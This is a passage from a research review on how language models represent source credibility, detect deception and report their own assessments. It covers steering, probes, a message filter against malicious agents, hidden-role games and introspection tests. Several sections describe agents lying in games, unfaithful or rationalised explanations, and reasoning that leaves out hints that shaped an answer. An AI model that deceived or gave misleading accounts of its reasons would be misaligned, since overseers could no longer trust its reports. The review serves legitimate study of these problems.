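One feature found with a sparse autoencoder was active for the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror. Adding this feature to pages from reputable outlets reduced the gap between the groups by 41% and preserved 75% of the effect of sourcing. It also lowered the scores of reputable outlets that were not used to find it, such as NPR, but only 61% as strongly.

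The feature clearly affects the answer, but it may not represent low credibility. Liao and Cao call its effect selective because the less reputable outlets' scores stayed the same, but they had not steered the model when it rated those outlets. A feature that only made "No" more likely would have produced the same result. Steering the model while asking whether the outlet is *un*trustworthy would separate the two explanations, because lower credibility should then make "Yes" more likely.

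### Deferring to a source and agreeing with a user

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave models trivia questions along with the same wrong answer, attributed either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed to be an expert. A single note from the verified source overturned 45% to 88% of initially correct answers in seven of eight models.

For each kind of note, the researchers subtracted the model's average activations without a note from its average activations with one. They then removed the resulting direction to test how much the model's compliance depended on that direction. The table shows the change in the share of wrong answers, in percentage points.

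| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from source | Wrong answer from user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing either direction mainly affected the matching kind of note, although the two directions were nearly parallel. Kumar and Chopra suggest that both mostly encode that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part encodes who. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with users slightly more than removing the user direction did.

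A stricter test left the text unchanged and shifted the models' activations along the direction that separates a source from a user. Shifting a source towards a user closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance between the two, and shifting a user towards a source raised compliance with the user. This is good evidence that the models' internal record of who made a claim affects how much they rely on the claim. However, the prompts contrasted "a verified expert source" with "the user", so the models may be recording claimed authority rather than identity.

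In Gemma-4-26B, the direction tracked whether a note endorsed an answer, but removing it only reduced agreement with the wrong source from 58.7% to 55.8%. This is another example of how information that can be read from a model does not necessarily control its behaviour. The model may store the relevant information in a form that a single direction does not capture.

The source was wrong in all the removal tests, so any loss of reliance counted as an improvement. Kumar and Chopra acknowledge that they did not check whether the models could still benefit from a correct source. Removing the direction may therefore make the models distrust sources whether they are right or wrong, which a fair test of vigilance has to rule out.

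In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced how a persuasive passage makes a model choose a wrong answer in a multiple-choice test. For each *attention head*, a component that carries information between tokens, they took the output from a run without the passage, inserted it into a run with the passage and measured how far the correct answer recovered. In models from four families, only a few heads in the middle layers made much difference.

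These heads copy whichever answer option they attend to. Earlier heads pick up keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and alter the options' activations so that the middle heads attend to the wrong one. A passage can therefore sway a model in a few steps, none of which obviously assesses the passage's author. But the patching tests used only questions on which persuasion had worked, so they provide little evidence about how a model resists a passage it has reason to doubt.

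### Trust in reviews and in one-line stories

Two other studies look for trust itself, but their evidence is weaker. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) used 1,400 accounts that people had written about things they bought. Other readers had rated how trustworthy each account seemed. Yeo and colleagues trained a separate probe on each attention head of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 80% of the accounts, and tested the probes on the rest.

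The best head predicted the readers' ratings with an accuracy of 66.5% in Llama 3.1, 61.8% in Qwen 2.5 and 66.9% in Mistral. However, each figure is the best of about 800 to 1,000 heads. If the ratings were evenly split and no head carried any information, the best of that many heads could still reach about 60% on 280 test accounts by luck. Llama and Mistral are clearly above that level, but Qwen only barely.

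Yeo and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the trust ratings. This made the ratings easier to read at some layers but did not change which layers were easiest to read them from, which suggests that training strengthened information the models already had. The study includes no intervention, so we cannot tell whether any model uses the information. The ratings measure how sincere an account seemed to readers, so a well-written fake review could score highly.

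*Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) examined which psychological theory of trust best matches the activations of GPT-J-6B, a model that is now very old. For each concept, including trust, GPT-4o wrote 100 one-line stories in which a software engineer showed it towards a colleague and 100 in which she showed the opposite. The difference between GPT-J's average activations for the two sets gave a direction for the concept. Cosine similarity with the trust direction was 0.92 for confidence, 0.85 for competence, 0.77 for reliability, −0.14 for benevolence and −0.85 for willingness to take a risk.

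Debnath and colleagues conclude that GPT-J is closest to Castelfranchi's theory, which treats trust as a set of beliefs about another person's competence, willingness and predictability. The theory's concepts had an average similarity of 0.73, compared with 0.45 for Mayer's theory. Most of that gap comes from two of Mayer's concepts, benevolence and risk. Without them, his theory's average would be about 0.72. They did not test a probe's accuracy or intervene on the model. GPT-J never had to decide whether to trust anyone, so the result concerns how it relates the concept of trust to other concepts.

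### Using attention to accept or reject messages

He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, built a filter for messages between agents. It uses *attention weights*, which measure how strongly one token draws on another. For each attention head, the filter combines the weights from the last token to the *n* tokens of the message:

attention to message = (a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ)^(1/n)

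If a message had three tokens with weights of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005, the result would be 0.01. The filter then works as follows:

1. Llama 3.1-8B reads the task, the earlier messages and the new message. The filter averages each head's result over all the layers, which gives 32 numbers.
2. Six logistic classifiers turn these numbers into probabilities that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
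3. The filter rejects the message if any probability exceeds its threshold. If the probability of a factual error is in an uncertain middle range, Gemini 2.0 Flash checks the claim with Google Search.
4. The filter also keeps a record of each agent. It removes an agent if it has flagged more than 80% of the agent's messages over the latest 20 queries.

He and colleagues set each threshold to maximise the share of faulty messages flagged minus the share of sound messages flagged.

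He et al. tested the filter on groups of agents under four kinds of attack. It flagged 77% to 90% of malicious messages, and 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. Using the record of past messages, they identified every attacker and removed no honest agents. They say that the filter lowers accuracy by less than 2% when nobody is attacking, but in their results the error rate rises by up to 4.1 percentage points.

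The meaning of the attention weights is less clear. The false statements and the biased ones in the training data came from two existing datasets, and GPT-4o wrote the examples of the other four faults. A classifier trained to detect false statements could therefore succeed by recognising the style of one dataset. Long messages may also receive less attention per token regardless of their quality. The attack tests are better evidence because their messages came from other sources, but Gemini's fact-checking contributed to those results.

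He and colleagues also report that attention separated sound messages from faulty ones much better than a model's stated ratings did. They interpret this as a mismatch between a model's internal signals and its output, but the attention came from Llama and the ratings from GPT-4o. Their classifiers had also been trained on examples of each fault, while GPT-4o had only a prompt. Testing for such a mismatch would require both measurements from the same model.

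None of the six faults concerns what the sender stands to gain. A sender that told a fluent, relevant lie in one of every ten messages could also avoid removal for a long time. If the filter caught 85% of its lies and wrongly flagged 8% of its other messages, it would flag about 16% of the sender's messages, far below the 80% needed to remove it.

### Representing what someone else believes

To tell a lie from an honest mistake, a receiver needs to consider what the sender believes. Research on how networks do this began with networks built to do it. In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet, which learned to model unfamiliar agents only by watching their behaviour. Oguntola and colleagues later proposed rewarding reinforcement learning agents for predicting one another's beliefs.

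Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, tested whether ordinary language models represent what a character in a story believes. In one story, Noor, a barista, fills a jug with oat milk, then a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement, such as that the jug contains oat milk, and trained probes on Mistral-7B's attention heads to predict whether the statement was true and, separately, whether the character believed it.

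Many attention heads carried information about the truth, but most predicted Noor's belief no better than chance. A small group in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. Zhu and colleagues then steered the most informative heads. The table shows the share of questions about characters' beliefs that each model answered correctly. The last column shows the share of stories for which the model got both versions right.

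| Model | Steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | Character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | Character's belief, as distinct from the truth | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Character's belief, as distinct from the truth | 63% | 74% | 38% |

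A probe could read the character's belief, but steering along the direction that predicted it did not help. In Mistral, steering away from the direction that predicted the truth raised the share of stories with both versions answered correctly from 31% to 41%. Steering along the direction that separated the character's belief from the truth raised it to 58%. In DeepSeek, steering along that direction hardly changed the share and mostly replaced one kind of error with another. Both models are small and old, and the causal evidence is good for Mistral but weak for DeepSeek.

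Suppose Noor tells a customer that the jug contains oat milk. She is lying if she saw the swap and mistaken if she missed it. A receiver that represented her belief separately from the truth would have the information it needs to distinguish the two, but no one in Zhu and colleagues' stories tries to mislead.

### A liar's activations and a listener's

Probes have had more success detecting a model's own deception. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) had language models play a text version of the game *Among Us*. The post *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception* reports that probes trained on a very simple dataset, factual questions with an instruction to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest model, also worked well in the game.

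Impostors often tell the truth, so *Telling FIBS* (2026), a later study of deception probes, labels the speaker's role and the truthfulness of each statement separately. Crew members rarely lied, so all 1,616 of its examples of lying crew came from models given an extra instruction to assert a particular falsehood.

Some signs of deception appear before the deceptive act. In *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026), a probe's predictions of whether an agent would later deceive had an average AUROC of 0.51 at the start of a task, close to chance, and 0.80 after ten steps. Steering along the direction between honest and deceptive runs turned 56% of selected deceptive runs into honest ones. *AgentDecept* (2026) uses probes to monitor agents' deceptive reports during or after a task, with falsification, concealment and equivocation as separate targets.

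These findings do not show that a model can recognise deception by others. An impostor's instructions state its role, and its record of the game includes what it did, so a probe on its activations can use facts the impostor already has. A crew member has to infer those facts from what it sees and hears. To find out whether a crew member suspects the impostor, a researcher would have to read the crew member's activations as it processes the impostor's statement.

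### Receivers facing a live sender

A brief search of arXiv in December 2026 found no study that probes a receiver's activations while a strategic sender tries to mislead it, though one may exist. The studies above cover only parts of this case. Kumar and Chopra provide causal evidence about who made a claim, and Liao and Cao about a news outlet's reputation, but the sources in both studies have no motives and never respond to the model. Zhu and colleagues' characters have beliefs but don't send messages. He and colleagues read attention during live exchanges that include malicious agents, but their filter works separately from the receiving agents and checks messages for faults.

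Studies of hidden-role games track suspicion during play by asking the players. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) measures how each accusation in the game Werewolf changes observers' beliefs about the accuser and the accused. *MafiaScope* (2026) records players' suspicions throughout games of Mafia. In one set of 30 games, agents voted for the player they had just named as their top suspect in 176 of 204 cases.

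These games would be a good setting for the missing experiment. A researcher could run the listeners on an open-weight model and save their activations before and after each accusation. A probe trained on the accuser's true role would show whether those activations contained evidence of deception, and the listeners' reports and votes would show whether their judgements reflected it. Replaying the same accusation from an honest player would test whether the probe was responding only to the words. Patching a listener's activations from one version into the other would show whether the difference affects its vote.

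## Whether agents can report their own assessments

Outsiders usually can't read the activations of commercial models, but anyone can ask a model for its assessment of a seller. The answer describes that assessment only if it matches what determined the model's action.

### Three kinds of report

An agent can give a probability when asked, keep a running record of its beliefs, or explain a decision. Each kind of report needs its own test.

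Suppose the buyer, when asked, says there is a 0.6 chance that the indiscriminate seller's car is sound. That estimate is correct, but the buyer may not act on it. At 0.6 the car is worth €7,600 on average, so a buyer that acts on its answer should refuse to pay more. If it keeps buying at prices up to €9,000, it is acting as if the probability were at least 0.83. A researcher can find the highest price the buyer will pay by varying the price in conversations where nobody asks for a probability.

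Some systems make an agent keep a running record of its view of every other agent and update it as evidence arrives. If the record is accurate, it changes when the evidence changes, and the agent's actions change when the record does. A researcher can test whether the actions depend on the record by editing one entry and nothing else.

**An explanation given during or after a decision** names reasons, so a researcher can remove a reason and see whether the decision changes. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) compared the attribute a model named as its main reason with the one that best accounted for its choices. The two differed in 314 cases. Removing the attribute that best accounted for the choices changed the decision 59.2% of the time, while removing the stated one changed it 36.0% of the time. The stated reasons had some influence, but less than the models' answers implied.

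Models can also overstate how much they rely on a factor. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined credit decisions and found that Claude rated an applicant's foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases. But the weights fitted to the models' choices showed that they relied on it less than the lender did, even though they were supposed to follow the lender's policy.

### Explanations that leave out a source

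Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, which looks like an explanation of the decision as it happens. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the answer. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the models mostly did not mention these hints in their written reasoning.

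A seller's recommendation can work like such a hint. It could raise the buyer's bid by €1,000 even though the buyer's reasoning mentions only the mileage. The buyer might still be able to report the seller's influence if asked.

Explanations can also come from outside the agent. Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, designed a game in which three GPT-4 agents try to avoid punishment for a robbery. They exchange private messages, which are cheap talk, and then simultaneously announce whether each of the others is guilty. Their instructions make them con artists, honest and trusting people, or politicians. To explain an agent's choice, the researchers simulate the next step many times and calculate three things:

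- the average payoff to each player if the agent makes that choice
- the actions the other players would most probably take
- how strongly each pair of players' payoffs rise and fall together when everyone acts freely

The last one measures shared interests, so a researcher could use it to check whether an agent relies more on cheap talk from players whose interests match its own. Orner and colleagues ran user studies on this game and on a version of Diplomacy without messages, and report that people found the explanations useful.

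But these methods explain a choice by simulating its consequences, so even a useful explanation may not describe how the agent decided. If two agents behaved alike in the simulations, they would get the same explanation, even if one trusted a partner for a good reason and the other trusted the same partner because of a flattering message.

### Records kept during play

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, compared an agent's own account with its model of its opponents and with an outside view. Six language models played poker against one another and against five simple programs with fixed styles. Bets are signals in poker, because a large bet suggests a strong hand but the player may be bluffing. TriEx records three things about each decision:

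1. Before acting, the agent writes a short explanation and a structured list of claims about its decision.
2. The agent keeps scores from 0 to 1 for five traits of each opponent, such as aggressiveness and how often it bluffs, and updates them after each hand.
3. Another language model and a rule-based program compare the explanation with the action and with facts such as the chance of winning.

The outside model judged 31% of explanations to be rationalisations before any shared cards were dealt, and 61% to 65% afterwards. It judged 77% of explanations for high-risk actions to be rationalisations, compared with 38% for other actions. Wang and colleagues conclude that explanations become less faithful as decisions become more complex.

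However, their audit compares the explanation with the state of the game, not with the process that produced the action. If an agent overrates its hand, bets for that reason and says so, it has faithfully explained a bad decision, but the audit may call the explanation a rationalisation. The rule-based program also classed all 278 high-risk actions as rationalised, which suggests that its criteria partly measure risk.

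A more direct test showed that the agents used their scores for opponents. The researchers changed one score, for example raising aggressiveness from 0.50 to 0.92, and kept the rest of the situation the same. The agents changed their action in about a quarter of cases, and the shifts went in the expected direction almost 90% of the time. However, the summary results cover aggressiveness and risk tolerance but not the bluffing score, which is the closest of the five scores to a reliability estimate.

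In *TriEx*, the agent writes its own record. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, had ordinary code keep it instead. Their agents played Werewolf, in which three of nine players are secretly werewolves. After each public event, the code updates an observer's belief about a player:

change in log odds = weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of the source

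Suppose the observer gives a player a 30% chance of being a werewolf, and an accusation has a weight of 1.5. An accuser with a credibility of 0.8 raises the chance to about 59%, while one with a credibility of 0.2 raises it to about 37%. Anyone reading the log can see how much the accuser's credibility mattered.

When all the agents could see their records, the top suspect was a werewolf 68.6% of the time, but the agents' actions matched that suspicion only about 21% of the time. Both figures include the werewolves, who know their teammates and rarely want to expose them. When only the good side could see its records, the top suspect was a werewolf 49% of the time, compared with about 37.5% by chance, and actions matched that suspicion 37% of the time. The records hardly distinguished werewolves from other players in those games, so the agents often had good reason to ignore their records.

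A mismatch in this experiment means that an agent and a program disagreed, so it does not show that the agent misreported its own view. A test of self-report would also need each agent to name its own top suspect.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a system log each belief change, the evidence for it, how reliable the source was, and whether the change should persist or spread to other agents. A filter would limit or reject changes that have little evidence and mainly exploit the receiving agent's weaknesses.

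In one of their examples, agents controlled by the seller in an auction bid and comment to fake strong demand. If the log traced ten bids to one owner, the buyer could avoid counting them as ten independent signs of interest. Such a log would show which updates the system accepted, but a researcher would still have to edit entries, as Wang and colleagues did, to find out whether those entries affect what the agent does.

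### Reporting the weight given to a seller

To measure how accurate a self-report is, researchers need to know the right answer. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (*Self-Interpretability*, 2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 characters with random preferences. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height. Each attribute had a weight between −100 and 100, and Macbeth preferred the flat with the higher weighted total. The training data included 50 of each character's choices but not the weights.

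The test had three steps:

1. The models made new choices, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights the models had learned.
2. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models did not state a choice, so they could not work out the weights from one.
3. The researchers correlated the reported weights with the learned ones.

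The correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For versions without this training it was 0.10 and −0.01, so the models were not simply guessing what most people want. Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters, and the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The correlations also rose for 100 new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation that researchers have found in people is about 0.80.

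The same method could test whether a model can report how much it trusts a sender. Suppose two sellers rate every car from 0 to 10, and training has taught a character to trust seller A and largely ignore seller B. Other characters would give the sellers different, randomly chosen weights, so the model couldn't guess the answer from the sellers' names. The table gives invented results for one character.

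| Attribute | Weight estimated from choices | Weight reported |
|---|---|---|
| Price | −80 | −90 |
| Range | 60 | 70 |
| Age | −40 | −30 |
| Seller A's rating | 100 | 50 |
| Seller B's rating | 10 | 50 |

The two columns have a correlation of 0.89, higher than any that Plunkett and colleagues found, yet the report is wrong about the sellers. For example, two cars might differ only in their ratings, with seller A giving the first car 8 and the second 4, and seller B doing the reverse. The weights from the choices favour the first car by 100 × 0.4 − 10 × 0.4 = 36 points. The reported weights give 50 × 0.4 − 50 × 0.4 = 0, so they predict that the model will have no preference. The researcher should therefore compare the gap between the sellers' weights, which is 90 points in the choices and zero in the report.

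Training fixes the weights in this design, whereas an agent given a new seller's record has to form its assessment when it reads the record. A researcher could test this second case by putting both sellers' records in the prompt, swapping them, and checking whether the estimated and the reported weights both swap.

A model may learn to use a weight long before it can report that weight. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models and tested them at several points in training. At an early checkpoint, Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the hidden weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. At a later checkpoint, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. Smaller Qwen models chose about as well, but their reports did not become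 accurate under the same training. In two of them, the reports were negatively correlated with the choices.

### Noticing a planted state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether models can report a passing internal state. Anthropic first presented this work in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (October 2025). Lindsey told each model that he could inject "thoughts" into its network. In some trials he steered the model along the direction that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters, and he asked whether it noticed anything.

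When Lindsey injected a concept at the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), there were no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The models reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed it to them.

Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate, and it must depend causally on the state it describes. That influence must be internal, so a report doesn't count if the model inferred the state from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, rather than just put the state into words. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

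Another of his experiments tested how a model explains its output afterwards. When the researchers inserted an unrelated word, "bread", into the model's response, the model later called it an accident. When they also added the concept of bread to the model's earlier activations, it accepted the word as intended. The model's account of its intention therefore depended partly on its earlier internal state.

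In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the first experiment on two large open-weight models with 821 concepts. At the best layers, Qwen3-235B detected 54% of injections and Llama 3.1 405B detected 32%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. "Apple" made up 75% of the wrong concepts Qwen named.

Some of the detections may have come from a general tendency to say yes. With one injection setting, Qwen also claimed, 29% of the time, to feel as though it had hands. Lederman and Mahowald still found more detections at some layers than these controls could explain. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found moderate detection rates without false alarms. They attribute the ability mostly to the training that turns a model into an assistant.

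None of these experiments planted a judgement about a sender. A researcher could add the direction for an unreliable seller, check that the buyer's bids change as expected, and then ask the buyer about the seller. The "apple" result suggests that the buyer might notice something is wrong and simply guess a common complaint about car dealers. To test for this, the researcher should also plant unrelated states and see whether the complaint still appears.

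### Whether the reports are only plausible stories

A model can repeat familiar reasons for distrusting a seller without consulting anything that affected its decision, and a test of introspection can easily miss this. In some earlier experiments, models predicted labels that researchers had derived from the models' own activations. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that simple classifiers could predict those labels about as well from the input text alone.

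The same problem would arise with the used-car buyer. If the prompt shows that half of a seller's claims were false, any reader can predict that the buyer will say it distrusts the seller. A second model should therefore read the same prompt and predict the buyer's bids. The buyer's report adds information only if it predicts those bids better than the second model does.

Singh and colleagues also challenged the evidence that models can detect planted states. They added trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, while leaving its activations unchanged. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported injections in these trials. Even when they had a separate answer option for manipulation through the prompt, the models could not reliably tell the two apart. They may have been detecting that something was odd, without any particular access to their own activations.

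Evidence is mixed on whether models know more about themselves than an observer could. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Binder and colleagues, who found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also cites Song, Hu and Mahowald, who found that models' judgements about grammar matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

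If a model trusts sellers for sensible reasons, a plausible account of those reasons will usually be right, even if it is only a guess. But researchers most need the model's report when it trusts someone for a bad reason, such as an impressive title, and a plausible account is then likely to be wrong.

Plunkett and colleagues set the weights at random, so a plausible guess about Macbeth's taste in flats would be wrong as often as right. This addresses part of the objection. The improvement with training also extended to preferences that the researchers had not set. It is still uncertain why the reports were accurate. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) describes Morris and Plunkett's concern that a report can be accurate without depending on the state it describes. For example, training might teach a model to favour high ceilings and separately teach it to say so. If something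 later changed the preference, the report would stay the same.

Atkinson and colleagues looked directly for a shared cause of models' choices and reports. They trained 32 pairs of models on the same choices, with one accurate and one inaccurate reporter in each pair, and measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between these two patterns of contribution averaged 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones, which suggests that choices and accurate reports often rely on the same parts of the network. But the two groups' scores overlap, so a low score does not show that a particular model's reports are ungrounded.

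A model trained to name a state may not report it in other circumstances. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) planted a "pain" state that changed a model's behaviour and that researchers could read from its activations. The model could learn to name the state without error. But when the researchers simply asked about it, in several ways, the model reported the state no more often than matched controls did, except in one case where the difference was 2.2 percentage points. A buyer's denial that a seller influenced it is therefore weak evidence that the seller had no influence.

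### Tests that need no self-report

Some researchers avoid the problem of plausible but false explanations by giving the model a decision that depends on self-knowledge. In the Delegate Game, from *Do frontier LLMs know what they know or know what they're going to say?*, a model can answer a hard question itself or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. A model that can detect when it is likely to be wrong should pass those questions to the teammate.

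Eight of 11 models, all now old, did better than chance on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. The correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had earlier got it right never exceeded 0.32. Even that correlation may come partly from visible cues, such as question length.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answers. The model is given a question it has answered before, without its answer, and told that the answer was wrong. If it can predict that answer, it can choose a different one. In a comparison version, the model is told instead that its earlier answer was lost. Several models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but the effect was limited, and some of them may have succeeded by answering more randomly.

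A similar choice could reveal doubt about a seller. Suppose a car costs €7,000 but is worth only €4,000 if it is unsound, and a mechanic can tell for certain whether it is sound. The check saves the buyer €3,000 whenever the car is unsound. An ideal buyer would pay up to 0.4 × €3,000 = €1,200 to check the indiscriminate seller's car, but only about €350 to check one that the scrupulous seller recommends. The highest fee the buyer accepts shows how much doubt it acts on, without anyone having to ask it about the seller.

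### How asking can change the assessment

A language model's earlier answers are part of its input, so writing that a seller is probably dishonest can influence its next bid. Asking the model about the seller's honesty can also suggest that the seller deserves suspicion, or draw attention to incentives that the model would have overlooked. Earlier experiments showed both effects. Warning agents about malicious advisers made them less successful with helpful ones, and reminding models to consider a YouTuber's incentives brought their ratings closer to the rational standard.

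In the Werewolf experiment, the good side won 20.5% of games when the agents could not see the records and 39.0% when they could. Better information about who the werewolves were does not fully explain this increase. The good side won more often when only the werewolves saw the records (31.3%) than when only the good side did (25.3%), although these comparisons were smaller and exploratory. Gao and colleagues do not settle on a cause. The records may have changed how agents spoke and acted in ways unrelated to their accuracy.

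The timing of a request for an explanation matters. TriEx asks agents for an explanation before they act, so the two may agree because the explanation shaped the action. The same applies to the Mafia games in which agents usually voted for the player they had just named as their top suspect. An explanation requested after the action can't affect it, but the agent can make one up to fit.

With software, a researcher can avoid this choice by copying the conversation just before the decision. One copy bids without being asked anything, a second gives a probability before bidding, and a third answers an unrelated question of similar length before bidding. Comparing the first two bids shows whether asking for a probability changed the bid, and the third shows whether an unrelated question would have had the same effect.

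Suppose the first and third copies will each pay up to €8,900 for the indiscriminate seller's car. The second says the car has a 0.6 chance of being sound, then pays no more than €7,600. Its answer accurately describes its own behaviour, but the unquestioned buyer was acting as if the probability were 0.82.
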